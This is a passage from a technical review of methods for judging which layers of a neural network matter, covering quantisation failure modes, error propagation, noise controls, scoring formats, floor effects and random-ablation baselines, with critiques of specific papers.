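The researchers argue that 4-bit and 2-bit models fail in different ways. In what they call signal degradation, the layers still work roughly as usual, but small errors build up until the model favours a wrong answer over the right one. In computation collapse, important parts of the layers stop working, so later layers receive almost no useful information.

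One test ran a fact through the original model and copied one of the model's intermediate activations into the quantised model. At 4 bits, copying the activation for the last word of the subject into an early layer made the right answer much more likely, so the remaining 4-bit layers could evidently use a correct input. At 2 bits, copying the activation had almost no effect.

They found the same contrast inside the feed-forward parts. Llama's feed-forward units have gates, and the sign of a gate's input largely determines whether the unit is active. At 2 bits, more than 30% of these signs differed from the original. Of the units that were among the most active 1% in either model, only about a tenth were in that group in both. At 4 bits, the feed-forward outputs still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals, even for facts the model got wrong, whereas at 2 bits the similarity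 was close to zero.

The two kinds of failure also responded differently to repair. Keeping the first two layers at 8 bits and the rest at 4 recovered 67.91% of the facts that the 4-bit Llama model had lost. Amplifying the prediction from the model's most confident layer raised this to 75.19%. In the 2-bit model, neither protecting sensitive parts nor adding small correction matrices worked.

If a layer stops working when rounded to 2 bits, the model can lose facts stored in other layers. A low score then shows that the layer needs more than 2 bits to work at all, but not that it stored the lost facts. Before inferring anything about storage, a tester should at least check that the rounded layer still produces roughly its usual output.

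Another experiment suggests that collapse can also begin in later layers. The researchers kept the first part of the model at 4 or 8 bits and reduced everything after it to 2 bits. The activations stayed close to the originals until the first 2-bit layer and then diverged immediately, even though that layer had received good input.

### Testing on facts that a model has already lost

The "failure subset" consists of the 2,116 lost facts. The 4-bit model got all of them wrong, so it scores zero on the subset by definition. That makes the subset useful for studying failures, but it is not a fair sample of what the model knows.

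The researchers chose these facts because the model got them wrong when quantised to 4 bits with GPTQ, so the failures reflect the rounding method as well as the precision. When they used AWQ, another 4-bit method, the model got 28.17% of the same facts right. Over a quarter of the failures therefore came from GPTQ's particular errors, since 4 bits were enough for those facts. The 28% is also a useful baseline for the repairs, because a different set of rounding errors will recover some of these facts by chance, whether or not it addresses the cause.

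The selection also makes each layer's damage look larger. Suppose rounding one layer loses 10% of all the facts the original model knew, and rounding every layer also loses those facts. They would make up 37% of the failure subset in Llama-3.1-8B and 82% in Qwen3-8B, where the subset contains only 497 of 4,055 facts. The heights of the 4-bit profiles are therefore not comparable between models.

Testing only the facts that the 4-bit model still got right makes a layer look less important, because those facts have already survived some rounding. Reducing layer 0 to 2 bits preserved 65% of them but only 52% of all facts. To measure what a layer does in the original model, a tester should score every fact the original gets right and report subsets separately.

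### Why Qwen3-8B can look uniform

*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* found that accuracy in Qwen3-8B fell smoothly as more layers were reduced to 4 bits. But Li and colleagues found dominant layers in the same model, and Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that its first three layers were among the most sensitive.

The size of the rounding error is probably the main reason. With the usual scale factor, neighbouring values are 2.3 times as far apart at 3 bits as at 4, so the squared error is about five times as large. A layer may work with the smaller error but fail with the larger one. The error also depends on the rounding method. In the comparison by Wickramasinghe and colleagues, their own uniform 4-bit rounding raised Llama3-8B's perplexity by much more than 100%, while GPTQ raised it by 18%. Rounding to 4 bits may therefore disturb the model much more in their profiles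 than in the factual test.

The measures also differ in that a fact counts as lost only if the model's answer changes, whereas the loss changes with even small shifts in confidence on any word. Ablating or binarising a layer could make the model worse at predicting ordinary text without changing many of its answers about capitals or birthplaces.

The experimental design may also contribute to this pattern. Li and colleagues restored one layer while all the others stayed at 3 bits, so a layer could stand out because it corrected errors from other layers or stopped adding to them. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since Wickramasinghe and colleagues rounded one layer of an otherwise intact model and also found sensitive early layers.

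Each profile could therefore be right for its own test conditions. An experiment could test whether error size accounts for the difference by rounding single layers of Qwen3-8B to 2, 3 and 4 bits with the same method, and scoring both the loss and the full set of facts each time.

### Early errors pass through more layers

Harma and colleagues attribute their results to the layers' positions in the network. In Llama-2-7B, errors from early layers grew as they passed through the network, while errors from late layers stayed more local.

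With residual connections, the mechanism is easy to write down. Let $e_k$ be a small error in the activations entering layer $k$, and let $J_k$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the layer's computation $f_k$ responds to small changes in its input. Then

$$e_{k+1} \approx e_k + J_k e_k = (I + J_k)\, e_k .$$

An error introduced by layer $\ell$ reaches the end of an $L$-layer network as

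$$(I + J_L) \cdots (I + J_{\ell+1})\, e_{\ell+1}.$$

If each layer enlarges the error it receives by 3%, an error introduced in the first of 32 layers grows to 2.5 times its original size, while one introduced in the last layer does not grow. The first layer would look 2.5 times as sensitive as the last by this measure, even if all the layers stored equal amounts of information.

In models such as Llama 3.1 70B, the running total of the layers' outputs grows with depth, so an early error also makes up a larger share of the next layer's input than a late error of the same size.

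But later layers can also shrink errors. If each one shrank the error by 3%, an error from the first layer would end up at 39% of its original size. Whether errors grow or shrink depends on the trained network, so early errors don't necessarily do more harm. In Qwen1.5-7B, for example, the middle layers were the most sensitive in the same test.

The test result also depends on both the size of the original error and how much it grows in later layers. To separate the two, a tester can measure the error immediately after the rounded layer and again at the end of the network. Dividing the second measurement by the first gives the factor by which the later layers amplified or reduced the error. A large ratio for the first layer would support the explanation that its position makes it look important, while a large initial error would suggest that the rounding is responsible.

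A change in the final output does not necessarily harm performance on the task. Harma and colleagues measured the squared difference between the two models' outputs, which can be large even when both models choose the same word. Their profiles therefore show where disturbances spread most, but give only indirect evidence of where disturbances reduce accuracy.

### Some layers are harder to round

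Two layers at the same precision can have very different rounding errors, because a single extreme value can make the rounding coarser for every value that shares its scale. Activations in language models often contain such values. Wickramasinghe and colleagues rounded all weights and activations in Llama3-8B to 8 bits, and perplexity rose from 5.50 to 608,566. When they rescaled the activations to control the extreme values before rounding to 8 bits, perplexity was 5.60. The trained model held the same knowledge in both cases, so the failure came from how the rounding handled extreme values. If one layer has more of these values than the others, it will look critical in a test that rounds activations, as *SliderQuant* does.

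The harm from rounding a layer's weights can come from a small part of the layer. Harma and colleagues took the 32 most sensitive columns of each weight matrix in Llama-2-7B and raised them from 6 bits to 8, leaving the other columns at 4. This added about 0.005 bits per weight on average but cut the excess perplexity from 0.5 to 0.3. Li and colleagues cite work in which removing a single weight severely disrupted a language model. If such a weight is in an early layer, rounding it badly could make the whole layer look important.

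Extreme values in a layer do not rule out that the layer stores information, because the network may use them for something it has learnt. Keeping these values at high precision while rounding the rest of the layer shows whether rounding them causes the damage.

### The input layer of an image classifier

In an image classifier, the first layer differs from the others in another way. In *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks*, Anderson and Berg (2017) trained a network of six convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, with binary weights and activations. Training also keeps a precise copy of each weight, and they tested the effect of replacing the binary weights with these copies.

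Doing so in all the convolutional layers lowered performance by only about 3 percent. The whole drop came from the first layer, and making the same change in any other convolutional layer did no harm. A tester who saw only these results might conclude that the first layer held the most important information.

Yet the first layer has only 3,456 weights, compared with 147,456 in the second. Each of its 128 filters has 27 weights, covering a patch of three by three pixels in three colours. At one bit per weight, the layer holds 432 bytes, less than 0.1% of the total for the six convolutional layers. It may be essential, but it cannot store much of what the network has learned.

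Anderson and Berg explain the difference geometrically. Binarising a long vector of normally distributed weights rotates it by about 37°. This is a small change in a high-dimensional space, where two random directions are almost always close to 90° apart. With only 27 weights per filter, the angle between random directions varies more, so 37° is less distinctive. The cosine of 37° is 0.80, which is about four standard deviations from the average for random directions with 27 weights, but about 27 standard deviations with the 1,152 weights of a second-layer filter.

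The pixel inputs do even more than the number of weights to make the first layer look important. A layer's output depends on the dot product of its weights with its input, and binarising the weights changed this product more in the first layer than in the others. When Anderson and Berg shuffled the inputs to remove the relationships between them, the products from binary and precise weights agreed less closely in the later layers but more closely in the first. The relationships between pixels in real images had therefore made binarisation particularly inaccurate in the first layer.

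Binarising the first layer may do so much damage because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. Suppose a filter has the weights (0.9, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3), which add up to zero, so a patch of uniform brightness produces no response. The best binary version is (0.45, −0.45, −0.45, −0.45), which adds up to −0.9. If every pixel has a brightness of 10, the original response is 0 and the binary one is −9. Making the first pixel brighter by 1 changes the binary response by only 0.45, so differences in overall brightness can obscure the detail the filter was supposed to detect.

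Anderson and Berg therefore recommend precise weights in the first layer of such networks. Their argument does not apply directly to language models, where the first transformer layer normally has as many weights as the others and receives embeddings instead of pixels.

### The last layer has nothing after it

Later layers may shrink an error made in a middle layer. Only the final rescaling and the output matrix follow the last transformer layer, so an error in that layer affects the prediction almost directly. This may help explain why *SliderQuant* found the last layer so sensitive.

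The last layer's sensitivity can't be explained just by the lack of later layers to correct its errors, because no later layer can amplify them either. If later layers mostly amplify errors, the last layer should look safer than the rest, and if they mostly correct errors, the first layer should. Sensitivity at both ends therefore needs at least one more cause, such as extreme activations in one of the layers or a final computation that depends on fine detail. Measuring how errors grow or shrink after each layer would show whether later layers mostly amplify or correct them.

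Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B and found that the late ones refine the current prediction and have little effect on later words. If the last layer works this way, rounding it could raise the loss on every word even if it only sharpened predictions that earlier layers had already made.

Protecting the first and last layers does not always help much. In a version of Llama2-13B with 2-bit weights, *SliderQuant* raised only these layers to 4 bits. Perplexity fell from 7.71 to 7.64, and average accuracy on four tests rose from 67.25% to 69.59%, although accuracy on one of the four fell by almost five points. The method already rounds these layers with special care, which probably left less error for the extra bits to correct. A layer's sensitivity to one kind of rounding is a poor guide to its sensitivity to another.

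### Separating the size of an error from sensitivity to it

The damage from rounding a layer depends on how large the error is and how sensitive the network is to an error of that size. A short derivation separates these two factors.

Let $w$ be the $n$ weights of one layer, $d$ the change that rounding makes to them, and $L$ the loss with all other layers fixed. For a small change,

$$L(w + d) \approx L(w) + g^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d .$$

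Here $g$ is the gradient, or slope, of the loss. $H$ is the curvature matrix, whose second derivatives describe how the slope changes as the weights move. Training moves the weights toward a minimum, where the slope is zero, so the term with $g$ drops out.

Now suppose $d$ is random noise whose components are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $d_i d_j$ is zero when $i$ and $j$ differ and $\sigma^2$ when they are the same, so only the diagonal of $H$ remains:

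$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \sigma^2 \sum_i H_{ii} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \sigma^2\, \text{tr}(H).$$

The squared length of the noise, $|d|^2$, is close to $n\sigma^2$ when $n$ is large. The expected rise in the loss is therefore about

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\text{tr}(H)}{n} \cdot |d|^2 .$$

The fraction is the layer's average curvature, which measures sensitivity, and the last factor measures the size of the error. HAWQ, a family of methods that give different layers different numbers of bits, uses this idea. Its second version ranks layers by their average curvature multiplied by their squared rounding error.

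Suppose layer A has an average curvature of 0.02 and a squared rounding error of 1, while layer B has an average curvature of 0.005 and a squared rounding error of 10. The formula predicts that loss will rise by 0.01 for A and 0.025 for B. Layer B therefore looks more important in a rounding test, although A is four times as sensitive to an error of the same size. The predicted rises also don't measure how much either layer has stored.

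A tester can estimate $\text{tr}(H)$, the trace of the curvature matrix, by averaging $z^\top H z$ over many draws of $z$, a list of random signs. A computer can calculate each product without writing out the $n^2$ entries of $H$.

### Why the formula fails for binarisation

The formula assumes a small change, but binarising normally distributed weights removes 36% of their squared length, so $d$ is 60% as long as $w$. The curvature at the trained weights may be a poor guide to the loss that far away.

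In a hypothetical network, moving one layer a distance $t$ from its trained weights raises the loss by $1 - e^{-100t^2}$, and moving another layer the same distance raises it by $5t^2$. For the first layer, the curvature at the trained weights is 200, so the quadratic approximation gives a rise of 100 at $t = 1$, but the actual rise is about 1. For the second, the curvature is only 10, but the loss rises by 5 at $t = 1$. The loss is therefore more sensitive to small changes in the first layer, even though large changes in the second raise it more.

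Rounding errors are not random, either, because the weights themselves determine them. With the best scale $a$ and signs $B$, the dot product of the binary weights with the originals is

$$aB \cdot w = a\sum_i |w_i| = na^2,$$

which is about 64% of $|w|^2$ for normally distributed weights. The binary layer therefore contains the original weights at 64% strength, plus an unrelated part about 48% as long as the original. Random noise of the same total size would leave the original weights at full strength on average. Binarisation weakens what the layer was doing as well as disturbing it.

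The term with $g$ may not vanish in practice. A trained language model is not exactly at a minimum, and a model with other layers already rounded is usually further from one. Li and colleagues tested two curvature-based estimates on Gemma2-9B. Neither reproduced the layer ranking that the team had found by restoring layers from 3 to 16 bits.

*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* offers a different kind of evidence that rounding errors are not random. At 2 bits, the main directions of the errors in the activations overlapped with those of the original activations at about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.3 at 4 bits. The researchers concluded that 2-bit errors interfere directly with the model's main features. But a high overlap may only show that the original signal has gone. If a layer's output were always zero, its error would equal minus the original output,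 and the overlap would be perfect.

### Noise of equal size as a control

Testers can avoid relying on the curvature formula by adding noise to each layer and measuring the damage directly. To add noise of relative size $r$ to a layer with weights $w$, draw a list $z$ of normally distributed random numbers and use

$$d = r\,|w|\,\frac{z}{|z|} .$$

With $r = 0.1$, the noise added to each layer has 10% of the norm of that layer's weights. The tester scores the network, restores the layer and repeats the test with several new noise samples.

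Noise of "equal size" can mean equal in absolute terms or equal relative to each layer's weights. If the weights in one layer are typically 0.01 and those in another 0.1, noise of 0.01 per weight would overwhelm the first layer and barely disturb the second. Noise of equal relative size is usually the fairer comparison, but the choice can change the ranking, so the tester should report it. Adding noise to the layers' outputs, again with a stated size, is better for studying position alone, because errors from noise in the weights also depend on the layer's input.

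In a second run, the tester measures each layer's actual rounding error and, instead of rounding, adds random noise of the same overall size. If rounding and noise do similar harm, the layer reacts that way to any error of this size, not just to rounding. If rounding does much more harm, the error probably falls on particularly important weights or weakens the layer systematically.

Plain noise is an imperfect control for binarisation because, unlike binarisation, it does not weaken the original weights. A closer control scales the original weights to 64% and adds random noise at right angles to them, with 48% of their original length. The result has the same length as the binary weights and the same angle to the original weights. These percentages apply only to normally distributed weights, so the tester should calculate them for each layer.

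If rounding layer 0 does more harm than rounding any other layer, but noise of equal relative size does about as much harm there as elsewhere, the layer's weights are probably hard to round, and a better rounding method may remove the difference. If layer 0 stands out in both tests, the network is sensitive to disturbances there. The layer may hold something important, or later layers may amplify its errors, and the noise test does not distinguish between these causes.

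In *Walking Noise* (2022), Borras, Klein and Fröning added noise to one layer at a time and compared how much each could tolerate. They also trained networks with the noise present, which led to larger weights and so made the signal stronger relative to the noise. A test of an already trained network should add noise only after training, because otherwise the network can learn to protect the layer being tested.

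## Choosing the task, the score and the control runs

After choosing an intervention, a tester still has to choose a task, a score and control runs for comparison. These choices can change which layers look critical, even when the network and the intervention stay the same.

### One test, three scores

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues removed single layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored each damaged model on MMLU in three ways. The first treats the most probable answer option as the model's choice. The second uses the probability of the answer as a continuation of the text. For the third, the model writes until it has given an answer.

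With both probability scores, removing the earliest layers caused nearly all the damage. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops. The questions and the removed layers were the same, so the difference came from the scoring.

Song and colleagues take this to mean that multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency need the full depth of the network. That may be right, but a written answer can also fail for the simpler reason that the ablation moves probability from the answer options to other text. Suppose the intact model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 and the three others 0.1 each, which leaves 0.1 for all other text. After an ablation, the correct option has 0.03, the others have 0.02 each, and other text has 0.91. The question still counts as correct under the probability score, which compares only the four options,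 but the model will almost certainly write something else.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, found many cases like this. They deleted half the weights of Qwen3-8B, spread over the whole model, and asked it the same questions with and without a list of options. Among the questions that the intact model had answered correctly both ways, the share that the damaged model could answer only with the list was 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. In these cases, without the list, the first token of the correct answer still had a median rank of 3.5 among the 151,936 tokens the model could have produced.

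The damaged model often produced the correct answer when given more attempts. Its most likely answer was correct for 37.8% of questions, down from 46.9% for the intact model. But when Wen and colleagues drew ten answers per question, at least one was correct for 56.3% of questions, almost the same as the intact model's 57.0%. A layer tester can use this design by scoring the same questions both ways after each ablation. If only the written score falls, the rank of the correct token shows whether the answer is gone or has only fallen below another token.

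### Changing the task and the score together

Song and colleagues also compared the effect of removing layers across tasks. When the model had to find the value that belongs to a given key, removing one of the first few layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B cut accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing later layers had almost no effect. The pattern was similar on HellaSwag, with drops of up to 30 points. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, however, middle and deep layers mattered a lot. In Qwen3-8B the worst drops exceeded 50 points, and layers 6, 23 and 35 were among the most damaging to remove.

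They concluded that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers, whereas reasoning relies heavily on deeper ones. But they scored retrieval and HellaSwag by probability and GSM8K by written solutions. In their MMLU experiment, deeper layers mattered more when the model wrote its answers than when it was scored by probability, even though the questions were the same. The differences they found between tasks could therefore come from the tasks or from the scoring.

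MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, comes closest to separating them, because Song and colleagues scored it by probability. Removing early layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 6 points, and removing some middle layers also lowered it, but the deep layers did not stand out. This suggests that the written format explains at least part of the GSM8K profile. A cleaner comparison would score both retrieval and mathematics by probability and by written answer.

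The GSM8K results are also hard to reconcile with each other. In their abstract, Song and colleagues say that reasoning relies on deeper layers. Yet when they compared LLaMA-3.1-8B with a version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they found both models highly sensitive to shallow and middle layers and described the deep layers as merely stabilising the result. In the next section, they cite the same profile of the R1-trained model as evidence that its reasoning emerges in middle and deep layers. They report no intervals and no random ablations, so a reader can't tell how much of this is noise. Some of the effects they interpret are tiny. For example, removing certain attention heads in layer 30 lowered accuracy by about 0.008, or four problems in 500.

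A second task is an essential control. If removing a layer hurts performance on one task but not on another, the network doesn't need that layer for everything. The comparison only works if both tasks use the same kind of score and the intact model scores about equally far above the floor on both.

### Answers that the scorer cannot read

A program usually marks written answers by searching the text for a final number or a block of code. Sheth, Assefa and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* that final-answer accuracy cannot distinguish a model that reasons badly from one that reasons well but fails at the last step of giving its answer.

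Shrestha and colleagues checked for this by measuring how repetitive the text became after they removed each layer. Removing layer 2 of Qwen made the text repetitive and sharply lowered the scores. Removing layer 24 of Mistral made the model ramble after a valid answer, without a matching drop in its score. When they removed layers around those that mattered most for mathematics and programming in Qwen and Llama, the text stayed largely fluent, so repetition does not explain the drops in those scores.

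The programming tests show that a loss of ability can be hard to distinguish from a formatting error. Without layer 23, Qwen often failed to match its brackets, which is a real error in a program. Some Mistral ablations garbled the marker that introduces a block of code, so a scoring program may reject code that would have run.

The simplest check is to count how many outputs contain an answer the scorer can extract, and to report accuracy both on all questions and on those with readable answers. Accuracy on readable answers alone can overstate the damaged model's ability if it produces them mainly for easy questions, so it helps to add a test that doesn't require the model to write prose, such as the short sums with one-digit answers that Shrestha and colleagues used.

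### Floors and ceilings

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on adding two numbers between 1 and 20 and on repeating a sequence of four words. The model got every sum wrong, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy on that task. It got 99.5% right on the copying task, where accuracy could fall only if an ablation made another word score higher than the correct one.

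Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can fall by any amount. On the copying task, the model was right almost every time, but the log-probability averaged −0.83, equivalent to a probability of only about 44%.

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compared removing the six attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose other 18 layers use a different mechanism, with removing six random layers. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 0.210 without the attention layers and 0.206 without the random ones. Borobia and colleagues took the similar scores as a sign that the amount and position of the removed computation matter as well as its type. But without its attention layers the model scored 0.214 on four-option MMLU questions, no better than guessing, and zero on GSM8K. When accuracy is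 this close to the floor, two damaged models will have similar scores whichever layers were removed.

Different floors also make drops hard to compare. Someone who knows nothing gets 25% on four-option questions but close to 0% when writing answers. Wen and colleagues deal with this by dividing each drop by the accuracy that the format has to lose, which amounts to

$$\frac{S_{\text{intact}} - S_{\text{ablated}}}{S_{\text{intact}} - S_{\text{floor}}} .$$

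A fall in accuracy from 65% to 45% is half of what a model can lose on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, but only 31% of what it can lose on written answers, where the floor is close to zero. Wen and colleagues found an average rescaled drop of 0.21 for written answers and 0.05 for multiple choice, so the difference in floors alone does not explain the gap between the formats in their study.

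Rescaling can't recover information once the score has reached the floor. It is better to choose questions on which the score can both rise and fall. *Thought Anchors* (2025) ablated attention heads and kept only mathematics problems that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time. Song and colleagues may have met the opposite problem in their retrieval test. LLaMA-3.1-8B stayed almost perfect without most of its layers, so they repeated the test on the older LLaMA-1 7B and found that layers 8 and 10 mattered too. They suspected that the stronger model had hidden such effects, but the two models may simply work differently.

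### Scoring an answer that the model has already given

Log-probability avoids the floor only when the tester measures it on suitable tokens. In the preprint *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) examined four models that write out their reasoning, two with 1.5 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. Mishra replaced one attention head at a time with its average output and measured how much the loss rose on a chosen set of tokens.

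Scoring the final answer, the natural choice, mostly measures how well the damaged model can copy, because the written reasoning usually contains the answer by the time the model reaches it. The loss on the answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036 nats, equivalent to a probability above 99.6%, and it rose by 1.2 to 1.7 nats when Mishra took the reasoning out of the context. A score based on these tokens gives almost no indication of which heads helped the model reach the answer.

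Mishra then used this score to choose which heads to delete, and compared the results with those from a ranking based on the reasoning tokens. Mishra compared the two rankings at roughly the number of deleted heads that halved GSM8K accuracy under the better one, about 40 of 336 in the smaller models. Accuracy was 27.6 points lower with the answer-token ranking than with the reasoning-token ranking in one 1.5B model (95% interval 18.8 to 37.3), and 32.2 points lower in the other (26.4 to 38.6). The answer-token ranking did worse in all five repeats for each model, each with a new sample of calibration problems.

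Part of this loss came from broken formatting, since only 56–64% of the outputs had a readable answer, compared with over 97% under the better ranking. The intact models scored 63% and 74%, and subtracting the extra loss from half of those scores leaves only about 4–5% of all answers correct, so most of the readable answers must also have been wrong.

The results for the two 7B models are inconclusive. One lost 20.5 points, with an interval from a gain of 7.4 to a loss of 38.4. The other gained 1.1 points on average, but its three repeats ranged from a gain of 18.8 to a loss of 22.8. Mishra rightly does not treat these results as evidence of no effect.

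Mishra also warns against judging such models by perplexity. In the distilled 1.5B model, the loss on reasoning tokens rose by 3.18 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 24, so Mishra overstates the result in the abstract by writing that perplexity barely moved while accuracy collapsed. The 7B models support the warning better. The answer-token ranking gave a lower loss in both and lower average accuracy in one, but three repeats were too few to settle the accuracy results.

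A further experiment tested how small a component can be before its effect is lost in noise. Mishra split the calibration data in half and ranked the feed-forward neurons of a 1.5B model separately on each half. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. The median effect of one neuron was a quarter of the change that numerical rounding could produce. Neurons within a group also interacted, partly cancelling each other's effects. A whole layer contains thousands of neurons and will normally have a measurable effect, but the split-half check works just as well for layers. It needs no extra runs if the tester has saved the score for each example.

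### The "model brain" of SmolLM2-135M

Perplexity can also make differences between layers look much larger than they are. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) tested the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, by replacing each layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights. Replacing layer 11, which Wietrzykowski calls the "model brain", raised perplexity on ten English sentences by 63,419% from the intact model's 22.60.

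Since perplexity is the exponential of the loss, a rise of $p$ percent corresponds to a rise in loss of

$$\Delta = \ln\left(1 + \frac{p}{100}\right).$$

| Layer | Label in the paper | Rise in perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Model brain | 63,419% | 6.45 |
| 10 | Deep reasoning | 9,871% | 4.60 |
| 1 | Input parser | 2,737% | 3.35 |
| 8 | Core reasoning | 2,396% | 3.22 |
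| 28 | Output final | 212% | 1.14 |
| 14 | Anti-layer | 5% | 0.05 |
| 17 | Anti-layer | −0.6% | −0.006 |

Layer 11 does 23 times as much damage as layer 1 when measured by the percentage increase in perplexity, but only about twice as much when measured by loss. Both columns are correct, though loss is the better scale for comparing layers because it is an average over tokens, whereas perplexity is multiplied by about 2.7 for each additional nat of loss.

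Some of the paper's comparisons do not follow from its numbers. It describes layer 11 as about a million times more important than layer 17, and the range of results as exceeding a factor of ten million. But dividing layer 11's figure, 63,419, by the size of layer 17's, 0.6, gives about 100,000. Even that ratio means little, because layer 17's figure is negative and so close to zero that a slightly different set of sentences could make the ratio almost anything. The strongest comparison the figures support is that the model's perplexity was about 640 times as high with layer 11 replaced as with layer 17 replaced.

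The replacement also needs to be chosen carefully, because averaging two layers is different from removing one. Unrelated weights would give the same correlation of about −0.50 that the paper reports between consecutive layer-to-layer changes in the weights and interprets as a wave running through the network. If every layer's weights have variance $\sigma^2$ and are unrelated to any other layer's, the differences $W_{\ell+1} - W_\ell$ and $W_{\ell+2} - W_{\ell+1}$ share only $W_{\ell+1}$, with opposite signs. Their covariance is $-\sigma^2$ and each has variance $2\sigma^2$, so their correlation is exactly −1/2.

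If the weights of neighbouring layers are nearly unrelated, their average is also nearly unrelated to the layer it replaces, and is about 71% as large as a normal layer's weights. The test is then closer to replacing the layer's weights with smaller random ones than to deleting the layer, and much of the damage may come from the false signals these weights produce.

Layers 0 and 29 have only one neighbour, so the replacement is undefined for them. The table lists a 0.0% rise for both and labels them redundant, presumably because the program left them unchanged. Another experiment in the same paper contradicts this label for layer 29. Adding random noise half as large as the typical weight to that layer raised perplexity to 1,289, higher than for any other layer tested except layer 11 (4,323).

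The evidence for "anti-layers", which supposedly make the model worse, is even weaker. Replacing layer 14 raised perplexity by 5%, so by this test the layer helps. Replacing layer 17 lowered the loss by 0.006 nats. If the ten sentences contain 150 tokens and the replacement changes the loss on each token by around 0.3 nats in either direction, the standard error is 0.024 nats, four times the effect.

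The paper also cites the noise experiment as evidence for anti-layers, because perplexity was 19.4 with noise in layer 14 and 18.5 with noise in layer 17, both below the intact model's 22.60. However, most of the percentages in the paper's table of weight changes imply an intact perplexity of about 18.1. If that was also the baseline for the noise experiment, the noise made the model slightly worse in both cases. The paper quotes even lower values of 18.2 and 17.6, but these were measured after further training of the noisy layer, and such training brought perplexity below 22.60 for layers 23, 24 and 27 as well.

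Wietrzykowski then used the map to design a 12-layer network that trains in stages, with most of the training going to the supposedly critical layers. It reached a validation loss of 0.127, compared with 0.599 for a network trained uniformly for the same 656 steps. The gain could come from training in stages or from copying trained layers into untrained ones, so it does not confirm the map. Training a network in the same stages with the importance labels shuffled would have tested whether the map contributed to the gain. The paper's explanation, that the core layers received about eight times as much training, is also doubtful, since uniform training updates every layer at every step.

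The evidence supports only the claim that, on ten sentences, layer 11 was the most sensitive of the tested layers to two different disturbances of its weights. The noise result strengthens this claim because the noise had the same relative size in every layer. The study did not test reasoning, so the labels "core reasoning" and "model brain" are guesses. A larger test would have taken little compute on a model of this size. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, for instance, reports that its sensitivity ranking for GPT-2 held with 51,200 tokens of test text instead of 2,000, and with text from a different collection.

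### Comparing with random ablations

Breaking any part of a network is likely to do some damage. To show that a chosen set of components matters more than most, a tester also removes random sets of the same size and compares the results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by an average of 40.6%, while removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0%.

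Three random ablations are too few for a control. Mishra found a head in the distilled 7B model whose removal cut GSM8K accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%. For comparison, Mishra removed three random heads from early layers, one at a time. The first two removals each changed accuracy by less than 2 points, but the third lowered it by 45.4 points. The average drop, 14.9 points, is not close to any of the three results. If Mishra had tested only the first two, the selected head would have looked unique. Mishra draws no conclusion from this experiment and recommends testing 10 to 20 random heads for each part of the network.

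Averages are especially likely to mislead when the score is perplexity, because one extreme result can dominate them. When Borobia and colleagues removed six random layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, perplexity averaged 41,154 over five draws, compared with 625 after they removed the six attention layers. The paper reports that perplexity was on average 66 times higher after random removal, while noting that the random results vary greatly. Nearly all of that difference came from one draw, which included layer 0 and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged only 350, so a typical random draw did less harm than removing the attention layers.

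The random sets should also come from the same depths as the selected set. None of the six attention layers is layer 0, but a random choice of six from 24 layers includes layer 0 a quarter of the time. When removing parts of layers, the tester can take the same number from each layer in the random sets as in the selected set. *Thought Anchors* does this for attention heads because its selected heads were mostly in late layers.

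*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) shows how misleading a single matched random set can be. Kadir and Sonntag measured how far they could shift the answers of a model that answers questions about images by redirecting the attention of 100 heads. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer scored from −0.34 to 0.84, and all 12 sets chosen for attending to the right part of the image scored within that range. Two earlier papers had each relied on one random set. When Kadir and Sonntag blocked the heads from attending to the image, two of the selected sets did more harm than any of the 250 matched random sets, so this control can also support a claim.

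With $R$ random sets, of which $b$ do at least as much damage as the selected one, the usual p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1} .$$

The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random sets and 0.004 with 250. A tester who examines 32 selected sets and divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 32 needs at least 639 random sets for each selected set.

This method is of little use for testing a single whole layer. A 32-layer network has only 31 other layers for comparison, and the layer that causes the most damage when altered always ranks first. The tester can instead show the results for every layer and check whether the same layer stands out again on new data.

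### Repeats, data splits and intervals

Choosing the layer with the largest drop in score and reporting that drop from the same data exaggerates the layer's effect. If none of the 32 layers matters and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the worst layer will still appear to lower the score by about 3 points. Choosing the layer on one half of the examples and measuring the drop on the other half avoids this bias.

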